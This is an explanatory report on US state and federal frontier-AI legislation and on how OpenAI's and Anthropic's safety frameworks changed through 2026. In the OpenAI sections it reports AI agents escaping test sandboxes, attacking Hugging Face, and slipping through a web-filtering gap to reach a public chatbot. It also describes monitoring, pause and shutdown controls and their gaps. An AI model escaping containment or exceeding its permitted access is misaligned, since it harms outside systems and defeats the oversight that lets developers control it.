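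New York is also setting up bodies to apply its law. On 10 November 2026 it opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. A new state office will oversee them, and a $55 million research centre will help it review their safety frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The centre's experts will at least be able to tell the state if a framework lacks substance, which California's law doesn't provide for.

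A third law, Illinois's SB 315, also starts in 2027. According to Chip Dispatch, it has similar requirements and adds independent audits of companies' compliance. Such audits were one of the main duties California lost when SB 1047 failed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three states' laws as a group built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A company that sells nationally will probably follow the strictest rule on each subject everywhere.

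California brought the first big case in November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over incidents that summer in which its models escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems, including those of the platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing such models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) highlights the allegation that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety.

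Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to his complaint, OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The public nuisance claim rests on much older law than SB 53, so the case mainly shows what a state could have done without the new statute. No pledge could have given Bonta the power to demand documents and go to court when he thinks a company is withholding them.

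### Attempts to override the states

Federal law takes priority over state law, so Congress could override all three statutes at once, which is known as pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, rewrote the provision so that states which regulated AI would risk losing federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican governors and attorneys general had opposed it along with Democrats, partly because it threatened state laws that protect children and artists. A second attempt at pre-emption, in the defence budget that December, also failed.

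Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order.

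In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, offered Congress a compromise draft bill on AI. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

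The effect of this exchange on safety would depend on the strength of the federal duty. If Congress copied SB 53 and the federal government enforced it properly, companies in every state would follow one clear set of rules, and little would be lost. If the federal duty were weaker, Americans would lose Illinois's audits and New York's 72-hour deadline and could not replace them for three years. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill. SB 53 remained in force, and the Illinois and New York laws were due to take effect within weeks.

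### The argument from China

Supporters of lighter rules also make arguments that don't depend on China. A company that has to satisfy 50 states may spend more on lawyers than on safety, and a start-up can afford this less easily than Google can. Rules written for one generation of models may also be out of date a year later. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who rejects Trump's view that the dangers are a hoax, wants companies to work out their own standards first, after which Congress "could codify some of them". The argument for this order is that officials know less about the technology than the people building it.

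The comparison with China became more persuasive after R1. Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day Nvidia's shares fell. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed how narrow the American lead had become, and asked for relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. This is some of the most direct evidence that R1 affected the debate about regulation, but OpenAI had a great deal to gain from the relief and had opposed SB 1047 on similar grounds before R1 existed.

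Members of Congress who named DeepSeek in their bills mostly wanted to restrict the Chinese company rather than loosen rules on American ones. In January 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of Chinese AI and exports of American AI to China. In February Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced a bill to keep DeepSeek's software off government devices. Concern about China also did not always mean support for lighter rules at home. Hawley later became one of the main Republican supporters of mandatory safety tests.

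By 2026, opponents of regulation usually spoke of China in general. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, but that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

The risk of falling behind China is a serious argument against a long pause that binds only American companies, but a much weaker one against laws such as SB 53. Writing a safety framework and reporting an accident take little of a frontier company's time, and neither stops it from training its next model. China also has its own binding AI rules. The argument is stronger against a shutdown order or a ban on releasing dangerous models, because either could make a company lose its lead, but Congress would still have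 to weigh that loss against the harm the model might do to Americans.

### Congress in autumn 2026

Industry leaders' warnings about frontier models, on top of the summer's hacking incidents, put Congress under pressure in September 2026. More lawmakers were now willing to regulate, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, cautioned that the process might not be quick. Members had at least four bipartisan plans to choose from:

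| Proposal | What it would do | Department in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan, House | Require public safety frameworks; suspend state laws on AI development for three years | Commerce |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Require reasonable precautions; allow the government to block unsafe models; override state AI laws | Commerce |
| Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, Senate | Set up a federal programme to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Energy |
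| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, House | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; allow the government to order shutdowns | Homeland Security |

The Senate negotiators' draft went furthest beyond the laws that states had passed. The negotiators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). SB 53 requires a company to keep to its own plan, while a duty of care would also require it to show that the plan was good enough. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws but give the federal government a power that no state has.

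Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. That is a sensible reason for a statute, given how quickly Trump ended Biden's reporting system. Trahan argued for the Commerce Department, where she thought the public could follow the work better than inside the security agencies.

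Supporters of federal rules disagreed about whether those rules should override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, opposed this if the national standard was too weak, and asked for independent testing. Trump opposed new federal rules altogether. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He could veto any bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to pass it.

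On 29 September, the day Trump and six company heads signed the Accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him, said the committee would not act before the November elections. In October Cantwell published her own framework for catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The House proposal has much the same purpose as the directive Europe had abandoned the year before.

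Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, are forming a House caucus on AI safety. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. Bernie Sanders has gone further and called for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

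Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who is leaving office, doubts that any of this will produce strong rules. He argued that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and pay for politicians' campaigns, and that Congress will not "bite the hand that feeds it". California and New York both settled for much lighter duties after companies objected to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, which partly supports his argument. The lighter laws still require more of companies than anything Congress has passed.

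## OpenAI's release thresholds and its compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligent AI, but former insiders say it never delivered that computing power. In December 2023 it set limits on how dangerous a model it would release or continue developing. OpenAI loosened these limits in April 2025, but in August 2026 it paused work on a new model because of one of them.

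### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort.

The words "to date" limited the promise to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company was using 1,000 units a year by 2026, the team's share that year would be half a percent. OpenAI also didn't say when the team would receive the compute, so it could supply very little at first and still claim to be on schedule.

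Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%. About half a dozen people told the magazine that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips, and that the company had never made clear how it would calculate the share. These sources were anonymous, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. When he resigned that month, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

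Several senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it would honour the pledge. On 1 August 2024 Sam Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", "as we said last July". But his version dropped the words "to date" from the July 2023 pledge, which could make the total larger. It also let OpenAI count any safety work, including filters and tests that products on sale would have needed anyway.

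OpenAI has published no figures that would let outsiders check either version. If the insiders are right, the company first departed from the pledge and then revised it, with Altman presenting the new wording as the old one. All of this happened before R1's release.

### The thresholds of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. It applied them to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to persuasion, and to "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without help. A model posed a medium risk on weapons if it gave experts meaningfully better help in making a known weapon, and a high risk if it did so for someone with an introductory university course in biology.

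OpenAI promised to score each model's danger twice, first without safeguards and then with them. The first score used versions that staff had adapted to do as much harm as possible. OpenAI could release a model only if its second score was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. Work that made the model safer could continue at any score.

One of OpenAI's worked examples came close to predicting the events of 2026. In it, staff discover a better way to prompt models and forecast that a model still in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The company then stops training and developing the model until safeguards can keep the remaining risk at high or below. An outside audit confirms this before the model's abilities reach the critical level.

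A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff recommended how to apply the rules, but the chief executive made the decisions and could do so without the group. Only the board could overrule him. OpenAI also counted on the Superalignment team to help propose safeguards, but the team no longer existed five months later.

OpenAI rated its main new models of 2024, GPT-4o and o1, no higher than medium, so its release rule did not block either.

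### The revision of April 2025

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rules with version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The two versions compare as follows:

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI that improves itself |
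| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| What the levels measure | Risk, before and after safeguards | The model's abilities; OpenAI judges safeguards separately |
| Release | Only if the remaining risk is medium or lower | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Only if the remaining risk is high or lower | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
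| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Versions tested | Include models trained further for misuse | A model that rarely refuses; further training if, for example, OpenAI will release the weights |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results, as often as OpenAI decides | Independent tests if OpenAI sees a need and they are "available and feasible" |
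| Safety drills | At least once a year | No longer a priority |
| Rivals' conduct | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |
| Final decision | Chief executive, subject to the board | The same |

("Effective compute" means computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.)

OpenAI had a good reason to stop repeating its capability tests on models after adding safeguards, a practice it called a "flawed approach". A model that has learned to refuse may fail such a test and still help someone who knows how to get around the refusals. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, for example by paying people to try to defeat it.

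But the old rule set a rough threshold for release, while the new one depends on what OpenAI considers sufficient. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the company had committed to very little and had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI partly conceded this, since it expected to update the framework again before any of its models developed such abilities.

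OpenAI made its critical level easier to reach in cybersecurity and harder to reach for weapons. In 2023, one route to the critical level in cybersecurity required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, doing so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" was enough. For weapons, OpenAI had previously rated a model critical if it enabled anyone to make a known weapon. Now the model must enable a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole process of making a weapon without human help.

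OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it thought society as a whole had to deal with much of the problem. It would instead rely on investigations of misuse and its ban on using its products for political campaigning. One criticism reported by Fortune (2025) was that this turned a mandatory test for political manipulation into a voluntary one. In 2023, OpenAI had defined critical persuasion as a model's ability to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and a ban in the terms of use would do little to contain a model with that ability.

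OpenAI made this revision mostly in the open, publishing a list of twelve changes with the new text. But the list did not mention that the company had given up regular audits or that it would no longer routinely test model versions trained for misuse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the second omission.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The 2025 version also contains OpenAI's first competitor clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires against the same danger. It set these conditions:

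- it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did
- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this

Suppose a rival releases an unfiltered model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and OpenAI has an equally capable model almost ready for sale. The OpenAI model's filters still let through one dangerous request in twenty, but OpenAI's own standard allows only one in a thousand.

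Under the 2023 rules, the rival's release would make no difference. OpenAI would still have to improve its filters until the remaining risk was medium, or find another solution, such as restricting the model to trusted customers. Under the 2025 rules, it would also have to wait unless it used the clause, in which case it could announce that one in twenty was now acceptable and release the model. Any filter is more protective than none, so the last condition would be easy to meet. The only serious obstacle would be the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met that condition.

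In its announcement, OpenAI cited these conditions to defend the clause. It argued in the framework that a rival's careless release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce the danger to the world. It said it would stay more careful than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Critics, including Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, still objected to the clause. The conditions tie OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful company with a similar model, so if that company has no safeguards, the promise to be more careful requires little of OpenAI.

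OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause, since it would have had to say so publicly and had not done so by early December 2026. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Rivals can therefore influence a release even if OpenAI doesn't use the clause, and OpenAI did not promise to tell the public when this happens.

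### Less time for testing

The 2023 framework had been in force for five months when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Employees said it had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

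The Financial Times found the same pattern in April 2025, a few days before OpenAI revised the framework. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3, a new reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. METR also wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time before its release.

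OpenAI explained part of the change in the framework by saying that reasoning models can gain new abilities with less training than older models needed, so it was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up. Competition was another reason to hurry, and Altman had responded to R1 by promising to bring some releases forward.

A good automated test may find in a day what once took a team weeks, but it is less likely to find dangers its designers did not think of. The GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that long testing is for finding such dangers. OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing period, so it could shorten its tests without violating either version of the framework. The evidence that it did so comes mostly from unnamed people, but two newspapers and a named testing organisation agree that testing became shorter.

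### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to stop it, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The company has since acknowledged dozens of other cases in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet.

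In OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company explains that it was evaluating the models' hacking abilities and had reduced their safeguards to measure the full risk. Nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of danger in its 2025 framework, where it warned that models able to hack and to work for long periods without direction might get round its sandboxes and monitoring. (A sandbox is a test environment closed off from other systems.)

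The framework's thresholds, however, mainly determined which safeguards a model needed before release or before large numbers of staff used it, while the attack arose from a test. OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had not covered every run, in training or elsewhere, in which models used tools.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a related dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework. The Financial Times reported in August that it had done so in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. An employee who described OpenAI's precautions in late September was still using the title "RSI Preparedness Lead" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), so at least some of the work had survived.

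### Which pauses the thresholds caused

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its models several times in the summer and autumn of 2026:

| When | What OpenAI paused | Immediate reason | Did a threshold cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that its tests had missed | No |
| Late July, for two weeks | Some training of its newest models | The attack on Hugging Face | Probably not |
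| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Astra might have Critical hacking abilities | Yes |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | The attack, and evidence about Astra | In part |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet | No |

The July pause for the long-task model was the smallest. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that staff noticed while using the model. The company withdrew access and used what it learned to design better tests.

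The two-week pause is harder to classify because OpenAI gave two reasons for it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, cites both the attack and early evidence about Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the attack. The pause affected reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores) for models that OpenAI intended to release. But Kahn dates the pause to late July, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of 6 August. On 1 September, OpenAI linked the pause only to the attack. The threshold was therefore probably not the original cause.

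The pause of 7 August followed directly from the framework. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and that it was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also treats this pause as separate from the two-week one. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it was perhaps the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down one of its own models because of its hacking abilities.

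OpenAI's own rule had thus delayed its most valuable new product, but the company may not have followed the rule completely. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI halted only the work that failed its new security rules, and some training and evaluation of Astra continued.

OpenAI specified the controls on the same day, so it could argue that the rest of the work was allowed. But it described them in blog posts and never added a Critical standard to the framework. It had expected to update the framework before reaching that level, but on 18 August it was still planning the update. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. OpenAI partly kept its promise to halt. Outsiders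 can't tell whether the work that continued was safe enough, because OpenAI had given them no standard to compare it with.

### The release of Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

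OpenAI also built a test based on the attack on Hugging Face. It gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. The 2023 rules would have required OpenAI to show that the risk remaining after safeguards was no higher than medium. Medium meant roughly that the model made skilled attackers faster but could not replace them. The restrictions might have reduced the risk to that level, but OpenAI no longer rates the risk that remains after safeguards. It based its decision on its own judgement that the safeguards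 were sufficient.

### The pause in September

On 20 September an agent in training was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the system that translates web addresses and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had also stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools. The incident happened in the same month that Altman agreed to pace development.

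The agent did far less harm than those in July, but the incident was still serious because OpenAI had spent August strengthening its sandboxes. In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company wrote that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", an assumption that proved wrong. OpenAI promised to resume only after closing the gap and having people try again to break the system. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), it also expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

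OpenAI stopped because its containment had failed, not because of a capability threshold. It had already rated Astra Critical and released it, and the framework had no further level that could require a stop. Capability thresholds measure only what a model can do, so they can't detect a flaw in a sandbox.

### New rules for training

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a remedy. Developers would document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Ideally, the document would be a full safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI called this an aspiration.

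The company turned some of these ideas into rules on 18 November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The 2023 and 2025 frameworks mostly set requirements according to a model's abilities. The new rules follow the stages of its life:

- During research, frontier models train without access to the live internet, and OpenAI's strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment.
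- Before staff can use a model, it must pass a review. OpenAI also tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely.
- Before the public can use it, it must pass another review, with protection against both misuse by customers and harmful actions by the model itself.

OpenAI automatically stops work on a model in training if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central system can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

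The 35 seconds cover only the last step, after someone or something has noticed the problem. Under the August rules, as Fortune (2026) described them, the monitoring system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent could therefore have continued for an hour. The monitors also rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which does not always reveal the model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew this and had designed its training to reduce the problem.

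These are still company rules, but some of OpenAI's promises now have legal consequences. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The framework covers OpenAI's released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might escape oversight. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, so regulators will have to decide how much internal use the framework covers.

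## Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up with their abilities. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that one company's restraint does little good if its rivals carry on. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model, although its rules no longer required it to.

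### The safety levels of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework that any AI company published. It dealt with catastrophes that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the American safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials:

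| Level | The model's abilities | Protection of its weights | Protection in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of danger, such as advice on biological weapons that is too unreliable to use | Against opportunistic thieves | A model card, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of acting and copying itself without help | Criminals and terrorists are unlikely to succeed; states could succeed only at significant expense | Automatic detection of misuse; world-class experts try to obtain dangerous help and fail |
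| ASL-4 and above | Anthropic would define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic rated Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The promise covered training because a model can be dangerous before it is released, for example if someone steals its weights. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

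To keep this promise, Anthropic had to notice dangerous abilities in time. It planned to test its models every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning when the model had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the warning in one test would have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, or about two thirds of the dangerous level.

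If a model set off the warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume training with new tests if the warning proved premature. Otherwise, it had to define the next level and protect the weights accordingly. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic said it would not use rivals' behaviour as an excuse to loosen its rules. It would measure a model's danger against what people could learn from search engines and textbooks, and would leave other companies' language models out of the comparison. The one exception was an "extreme emergency". If, for example, a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe with AI and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it, the company might loosen its rules after consulting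 governments.

Anthropic's board could always revoke the promise by changing the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with the power to choose some of the company's directors. But Anthropic encouraged people to take the promise seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy that it was adopting "unilaterally".

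### Seven revisions

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the policy's versions, which shows these changes up to May 2026:

| Version | In force from | Main changes | How Anthropic disclosed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible tests, every six months instead of three; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Announced, with reasons |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes; the AI research threshold split in two | Logged as minor |
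| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Logged as minor |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Promise to pause removed; new reports and safety goals | Announced, with reasons |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Logged, with reasons |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Logged |
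| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Logged |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed on 8 July. Anthropic published each version openly, although a log entry attracts much less attention than an announcement.

With version 2.0, Anthropic also admitted that it had not fully followed version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to give the promised sixfold margin, because it could not reliably predict abilities that far ahead. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The missing margin still mattered, because it was supposed to ensure that the company would stop in time.

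Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic had widened the exception for competitors. If another company passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might lower" its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. The 2023 version would have allowed this only in an emergency on the scale of a reckless rogue state, so an ordinary careless competitor would not have been enough.

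### Insiders and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic made two decisions that suggest opposite conclusions about how seriously it took the policy. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for ASL-3. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers Anthropic had to be able to stop. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as an engineer with permission to use the weights and the skill to copy them unnoticed.

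Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that the company's evaluators had found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. It also limited how much data could leave its systems, because stealing a model's weights requires transferring a very large file.

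Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, without knowing whether the model was dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months and a large randomised trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The precaution meant extra work for Anthropic, and the classifiers annoyed some customers by blocking harmless questions.

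Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something very much like the policy. The work required many departments to cooperate, and a published requirement made it harder for busy people to put it off. This is good evidence that a voluntary rule can change what a company does.

Karnofsky's account of security is less flattering. Some staff had thought the ASL-3 standard was meant to stop even skilled employees with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. If the standard had covered such employees, Anthropic might have had to delay Opus 4 or release it in breach of the policy. Instead, the company changed the standard in the week before the release. It did so openly, and there may be good reasons not to require protection against a company's own best engineers. But if Anthropic can change a requirement that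 late, its promise constrains it less than the wording suggests.

Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. In March 2025, it named some abilities that would require stronger safeguards, but it never clearly defined those safeguards.

### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what the whole industry should do, and states of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

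For example, the policy had implied that Anthropic would need protection against theft by states before training models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Version 3.0 made this a recommendation for the industry. For its own models at that level, Anthropic promised to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and examine the models' behaviour systematically. It also kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards.

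Two kinds of document partly replaced the promise to pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic grades its own progress and describes the goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the dangers of its released models and of any internal models that pose significant extra risks, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. A highly capable model is one that could achieve in one year what took two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress.

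Anthropic also rewrote the conditions that depend on its competitors:

| Subject | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival builds dangerous AI without good safeguards | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | Anthropic has no general duty to hold back |
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever its safeguards fall short | The same, unless it uses the exception for rivals | If it is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |

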